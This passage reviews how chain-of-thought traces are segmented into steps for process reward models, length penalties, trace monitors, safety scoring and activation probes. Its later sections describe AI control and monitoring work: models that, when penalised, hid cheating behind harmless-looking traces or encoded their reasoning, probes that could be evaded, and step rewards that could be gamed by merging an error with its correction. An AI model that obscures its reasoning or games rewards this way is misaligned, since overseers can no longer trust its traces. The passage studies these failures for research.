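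*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) recounts that for PRM800K, in 2023, people judged whether each step was correct, and a reward model learned to predict their judgments. Math-Shepherd made the labels cheaper by replacing people with rollouts, labelling each step by whether continuations from it can reach the correct answer. The method of dividing reasoning into steps has changed less than the method of labelling them. Belkhiter and colleagues define a step as the text between blank lines, a definition they say they took from earlier work that includes the PRM800K paper.

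*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) objects that such cuts can make a reward model penalise a valid partial step just because the text breaks at an awkward point.

### StepWiser

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, tried to fix this by teaching a model to mark its own steps. They had noticed that blank lines often separate an equation from the words that explain it. Their rules for a good step, or "chunk", ask for three things:

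- All of its content serves one purpose, such as setting up an equation or stating a conclusion.
- Its lines form an uninterrupted line of argument.
- A new chunk starts when the work enters a new phase, for example when the model turns from solving to checking.

Xiong and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model divide correct solutions by these rules, and kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to include the chunk marks in their solutions. On average, the smaller model's solutions went from 9.6 blank-line steps to 6.0 chunks, and the larger one's from 9.9 to 6.8. Accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed.

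To label a chunk, they sampled 16 rollouts from its end. With Q as the share that reached the correct answer, they compared several rules, including these two:

- The absolute rule calls a chunk good if Q is above zero.
- The ratio rule calls it good if Q divided by the previous chunk's Q is above a threshold, which was 0.8 for the smaller model.

They used the labels to train two kinds of judge. One was a classifier that only gives a verdict. The other, StepWiser, first writes out its reasoning about the chunk, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its verdict matches the label. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first step that human annotators marked as wrong. The next table shows the average scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter judges. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with correct answers and its accuracy on solutions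 with wrong ones.

| Judge | Labelling rule | Trained on blank-line steps | Trained on self-marked chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Absolute | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Classifier | Ratio | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| StepWiser | Absolute | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| StepWiser | Ratio | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Using chunks as the unit did not change the classifiers' average scores, but it raised those of the judges that reason by four to five points. With the ratio rule, the gain was 0.6 points on grade-school problems and 9.0 on olympiad problems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that chunks filter out uninformative steps, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. The type of judge mattered more than the unit, since StepWiser beat the classifier by 9 to 12 points on the same chunks.

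The gain may come from the chunks' length rather than their coherence, since a chunk holds about 120 tokens and a blank-line step about 70. Xiong and colleagues did not train a judge on solutions cut into six equal pieces, which would have shown whether length alone accounts for the gain. They also left out models that write long traces, because labelling took too much compute. Labelling just the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions took about 14 days on eight processors, and cutting a reasoning model's trace at blank lines typically gives more than 150 steps.

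### One error in a short or a long step

A variant of the ticket problem shows how the division can move the blame. The correct total is 48 euros, and the model writes:

1. One ticket costs 96 / 8 = 12.
2. Children pay half, so 6 each.
3. The three adults pay 3 × 12 = 38.
4. The two children pay 2 × 6 = 12.
5. Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, so the total is 48.

Suppose that 13 of 16 rollouts reach 48 before the model has written anything. After the five sentences, the numbers are 13, 14, 4, 4 and 16. The ratio rule with a threshold of 0.8 gives these labels:

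| Division | Ratios | Text with a bad label |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence is a step | 1.00, 1.08, 0.29, 1.00, 4.00 | Sentence 3 |
| Sentences 1–4, then 5 | 0.31, 4.00 | Sentences 1–4 |
| All five in one step | 1.23 | None |

With short steps, only the incorrect sum is labeled bad. With a longer step, three correct sentences are labeled bad too, and training would make all of them less likely. If the step is long enough to include the correction, no label marks the error. Under the absolute rule, every step in the table is labeled good, because some rollouts recover after each one.

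Short steps can also hide an error. If the count falls from 15 to 13, 11, 9 and 8 over four sentences, the ratios are 0.87, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.89, and all four pass. Treated as one step, the four sentences have a ratio of 0.53 and fail.

How a solution is divided into steps also affects any average of step scores. Xiong and colleagues ranked correct solutions by the average score of their chunks to choose training data. If sound steps score 1 and bad steps score 0, a solution with one bad step averages 0.83 if it has six steps and 0.90 if it has ten, so dividing the sound parts more finely would raise the same solution's average.

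### When a crude cut is enough

The best evidence that developers can ignore natural units comes from work on shortening traces. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained models to drop steps that contribute little. They measured a step's gain, g, by how much it raised the log probability of the correct answer. If a correct trace of length L was longer than a target, they gave it a total penalty of

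P = (L − target) / target

and divided P among the steps in proportion to exp(−g/τ), where τ controls how strongly gains protect a step. A trace of 6,000 tokens with a target of 4,000 has a penalty of 0.5. If it had two steps with gains of 0 and 1, and τ were 1, the first would take 0.37 of the penalty and the second 0.13.

For their main results, they cut the trace about every 350 tokens and moved each cut to the next line break. They also trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with three other ways of dividing the trace.

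| Step | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 83.4% | 4,777 | 23.3% | 12,247 |
| Sentence | 79.3% | 1,319 | 21.3% | 4,128 |
| Text between line breaks | 84.4% | 1,450 | 22.5% | 4,307 |
| Text between marker words | 85.7% | 1,788 | 23.3% | 5,306 |
| About 350 tokens | 86.5% | 1,597 | 23.3% | 4,627 |

The crudest rule had the highest accuracy or tied for it. Cutting at sentences left the model less accurate on MATH-500 than before training. The AIME differences are small, since 0.8 points is about four of 480 sampled answers.

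Block size probably explains much of this. A block of 350 tokens holds about 12 sentences, and Li and colleagues got worse results with much smaller or much larger blocks. Their measure of gain may also suit long steps better. Like forced answering, it scores a step only by what the model could answer immediately afterwards, which favours calculations over plans. "Wait, children pay half" would gain little as a separate step and take a large share of the penalty. In a longer block, it would usually share a score with the calculation it leads to.

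Li and colleagues deleted late blocks from correct traces and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points when they deleted blocks with high gains, 5.5 for random blocks and 1.3 for blocks with low gains. A unit that no reader would recognise can therefore be good enough for deciding what to shorten, though it would be a poor unit for showing someone which sentence contains a mistake.

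Signals from inside the model have also improved training. Examples include AdaptiveStep, which divides reasoning at uncertain tokens, and the bonuses given at attention peaks. Li and colleagues' results suggest that equal blocks of the same average size would be a demanding baseline for such methods.

### Reading a trace whole or in pieces

A monitor is usually a second language model that checks a trace for errors or signs of harmful intent. It can judge the finished trace once, or judge each step while the first model is still writing. Only a step-by-step monitor can interrupt the first model, but it has to judge each step without seeing the later ones.

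*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compared the two ways of reading. Averaged over several monitors, the results were:

| | Whole trace | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Share of flawed traces missed | 0.383 | 0.422 |
| Exact step of the error found | 0.261 | 0.196 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed traces that a monitor flags and the share of sound traces that it passes. If all the averages cover the same monitors, both ways of reading wrongly flagged about 35% of sound traces, so the lower accuracy came almost entirely from missed errors.

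Monitors varied widely around that average. When checking traces step by step, one weak monitor passed only 18% of sound traces, while the strongest passed 97%. The study counts a trace as flagged if the monitor flags any of its steps, so every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, it would flag 76% of sound traces with 144 sentences but only 18% of those with 20 longer steps. A developer who switches from long steps to sentences would need a much stricter threshold for flagging a step to keep the same number of false alarms.

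The study doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because the step-by-step monitors not only read a divided trace but also saw no later text and had to make many decisions instead of one. A clean test would run the same monitor on the same traces, divided into sentences, paragraphs and longer chunks, and compare the misses and false alarms for each. Such a test is hard to find in the literature.

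### Chunks labelled for safety

*SafeRBench* tests 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests and uses its micro-thought chunks to follow how risk develops in each trace. GPT-4o divides the trace into chunks and gives every chunk one of six labels, such as inferring the user's intent, flagging a violated norm, turning the request into something safe, or giving directly harmful content. In a typical safe trace, the model infers the intent, flags the problem and moves to a safe alternative. In an unsafe one, it may infer the intent and go straight to harmful instructions, and any warning after that comes too late. A single verdict on the whole trace would not record this order.

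People agreed with GPT-4o's labels 89% of the time. That supports the labels but doesn't show whether another division would detect harm better, and some of the benchmark's scores depend on the division. Risk density is the share of tokens in harmful chunks, so dividing a harmful chunk in two leaves it unchanged. The risk trend, by contrast, adds up a score for every chunk:

R = Σ (t / T) × s(t)

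Here t is the chunk's position, T is the number of chunks, and s is +1.0 for harmful content and −0.8 for a turn to safety. If a trace has one harmful chunk followed by one safe chunk, R is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If GPT-4o divides the same harmful passage into three chunks, R is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.8 = 0.7. The same text now scores as harmful on balance instead of safe. Weighting each chunk by its length would remove most of this effect.

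### Why averaging hides a new error

Monitors can also read activations. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false or unsupported claims while a model is reasoning. They treated each sentence as a step, and Claude 4.5 labeled each one for whether it introduces such a claim and whether an error is affecting the reasoning by that point.

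A probe needs one vector per step, and a common choice is the average activation over all tokens so far. The newest sentence then has a weight of

tokens in the sentence / tokens in the trace so far

If sentences are equal in length, the fifth sentence makes up 20% of the average activation over the text so far, and the hundredth makes up 1%. A late error therefore barely changes the average, even if it greatly changes the activations in its own sentence.

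Averaging within a sentence causes a similar problem. Suppose every token adds something to the activation and later tokens keep it. In a sentence of ten tokens, all ten activations contain what the first token added, but only the last contains what the last token added. The plain average therefore gives the first token's contribution a weight of 1 and the last token's a weight of 0.1.

Lu and colleagues therefore used only the current sentence and gave later tokens more weight, up to 2.7 times that of the first. In a ten-token sentence, this raises the last token's weight from 0.10 to about 0.16. The table gives the probes' AUC.

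| Model | New claim: average so far | New claim: current sentence | Reasoning so far: average so far | Reasoning so far: current sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The probe detects a new false claim better when it reads only the current sentence, but this makes little difference when it assesses the reasoning so far. For that second task, Lu and colleagues' probe also received the score for the new claim. The best input for a monitor therefore depends on which of the two tasks it performs.

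New false claims were still harder to detect late in a trace. On the Llama model, AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last third, however the researchers combined the activations. Each activation reflects the earlier text, so leaving out earlier sentences removes only part of their influence.

The labels also make the task easier than real monitoring. Claude labelled the sentences with information about whether the final answer was correct, and had to find a turning point if the answer was wrong. Lu and colleagues then removed traces whose labels were inconsistent by their rules, for example where a long run of sound reasoning went wrong without a faulty sentence. This filter may have removed traces in which the reasoning failed gradually.

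### Influences with no single step to flag

Checking each step separately can miss a harmful influence if no single step contains much of it. In *Thought Branches*, for example, misleading hints influenced the model through many sentences, each of which moved it slightly towards the hinted answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint influenced a model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. A monitor looking for such an acknowledgment would miss these cases, however it divided the text. The study proposes adding monitors that read activations.

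Such a monitor would still have to combine evidence over many sentences, which is in tension with the lesson from Lu and colleagues. An average over the whole trace dilutes a sudden error, while a probe that reads one sentence at a time can miss a small bias spread across all of them. Lu and colleagues' running judgement of the reasoning so far is one way to detect both. In the traces they examined, it rose quickly after a faulty sentence and fell only after several sound ones. A running sum, like the CUSUM detector that Xu and colleagues used for entropy, could also pick up a weak but steady signal. Neither method would help if the activations in each sentence looked completely normal.

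### Stopping early

The unit determines how often a stopping rule checks the model. After the commitment boundary, the model's answer is often already settled, and the rest of the trace then uses tokens but may not change anything.

Belkhiter and colleagues stop on the basis of what kind of steps the model is writing. A small classifier labels each blank-line step. Restating the problem and recalling definitions count as constructive, while verification and final conclusions count as evaluative. The rule tracks

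R = constructive steps / (constructive + evaluative steps)

and makes the model answer when R has stayed below a threshold for five steps. On standard benchmarks this saved 20% to 50% of tokens with little loss of accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of competition problems, it saved 10% to 37% and cost 4 to 14 percentage points.

Other rules ask the model for a trial answer at each step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, compared several of them using merged steps for their own method. They split the text at blank lines, guess each paragraph's role from its wording, and join short neighbours with compatible roles until a step has roughly 200 to 1,000 characters. These are results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaged over five sets of mathematics and science questions:

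| Rule | Where it checks | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | | 64.6% | |
| Stop when answers agree | Ends of reasoning chunks | 36.1% | 82.7% |
| Stop when answers agree | Fixed numbers of tokens | 57.4% | 32.6% |
| Stop when steps are redundant and the answer is stable | Merged paragraphs | 63.0% | 23.8% |
| Stop when confidence is high | Transition words | 64.5% | 19.4% |
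| Suppress "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" once answers agree | Merged paragraphs | 65.7% | 25.0% |

The rules differ in both what they look for and where they check, so the table can't show which unit is best. None of them is described as checking after every sentence. The closest result for sentences is from Li and colleagues' training, where sentence-level penalties cut token use on MATH-500 by 72% and lowered accuracy by four points.

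Even after paragraphs were merged into longer steps, agreement between trial answers was not a safe signal to stop. In a pilot on olympiad problems, Liu and colleagues stopped the model once four merged steps in a row gave the same trial answer. Accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 56.4% when the model finished its reasoning. Agreement over four short sentences would presumably be even weaker evidence, since the model would have had less text in which to change its answer.

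Frequent checks also use more tokens. In the pilot, a trial answer could take up to 30 tokens. At that length, checking after each of the 144 sentences in a 4,200-token trace would use 4,320 tokens, more than the trace itself. Checking every 150 tokens would use 840. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer longer steps, whatever the model's own units may be.

A rule that detects steps written after the answer was settled would avoid some of these losses. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut traces at steps it classed as confabulated and at comparable steps in the same traces. Cutting at a confabulated step kept or improved the correctness of the final answer more often than cutting at a comparable step, which suggests that much of the text from the confabulated step onward was unnecessary. The study also found genuine changes of belief midway through traces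 for some harder tasks, so a rule based on how far the trace has progressed would stop some of them too soon.

### Training on the signal

If activations did reveal good boundaries, developers might want to use them in training to decide which steps to reward. But training this way risks changing the activations as well as the reasoning.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises experiments in which penalising bad reasoning in the written trace led models to keep cheating while their traces looked harmless. Penalising particular strings led models to encode their reasoning. A model trained against a probe might likewise learn to represent a bad step in a way that the probe doesn't detect. The experiments make this plausible but don't confirm it, because they concern written traces rather than activations.

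Signals shift when models train on them, but not always for the worse. *PRPO* cuts reasoning at entropy peaks and scores the pieces with a process reward model. The researchers considered whether falling entropy would make the cuts unreliable, but they report that the peaks became more pronounced during training. Li and colleagues found that, after training, a larger share of steps raised the probability of the correct answer, which they take as a sign that the model had dropped useless steps. A model could also increase that share by spreading its progress more evenly across steps, without reasoning any better.

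A model that marks its own boundaries and is rewarded for each step could also learn to raise its rewards by putting mistakes and their corrections in the same step. In the ticket example, grouping the wrong sum with its correction removed the bad label. Xiong and colleagues didn't create this incentive, because they used reinforcement learning to train the judge, not the model that writes the chunks. Developers who reward self-marked steps directly could test for this behavior by dividing the same traces with a fixed rule and checking whether the scores still improve.
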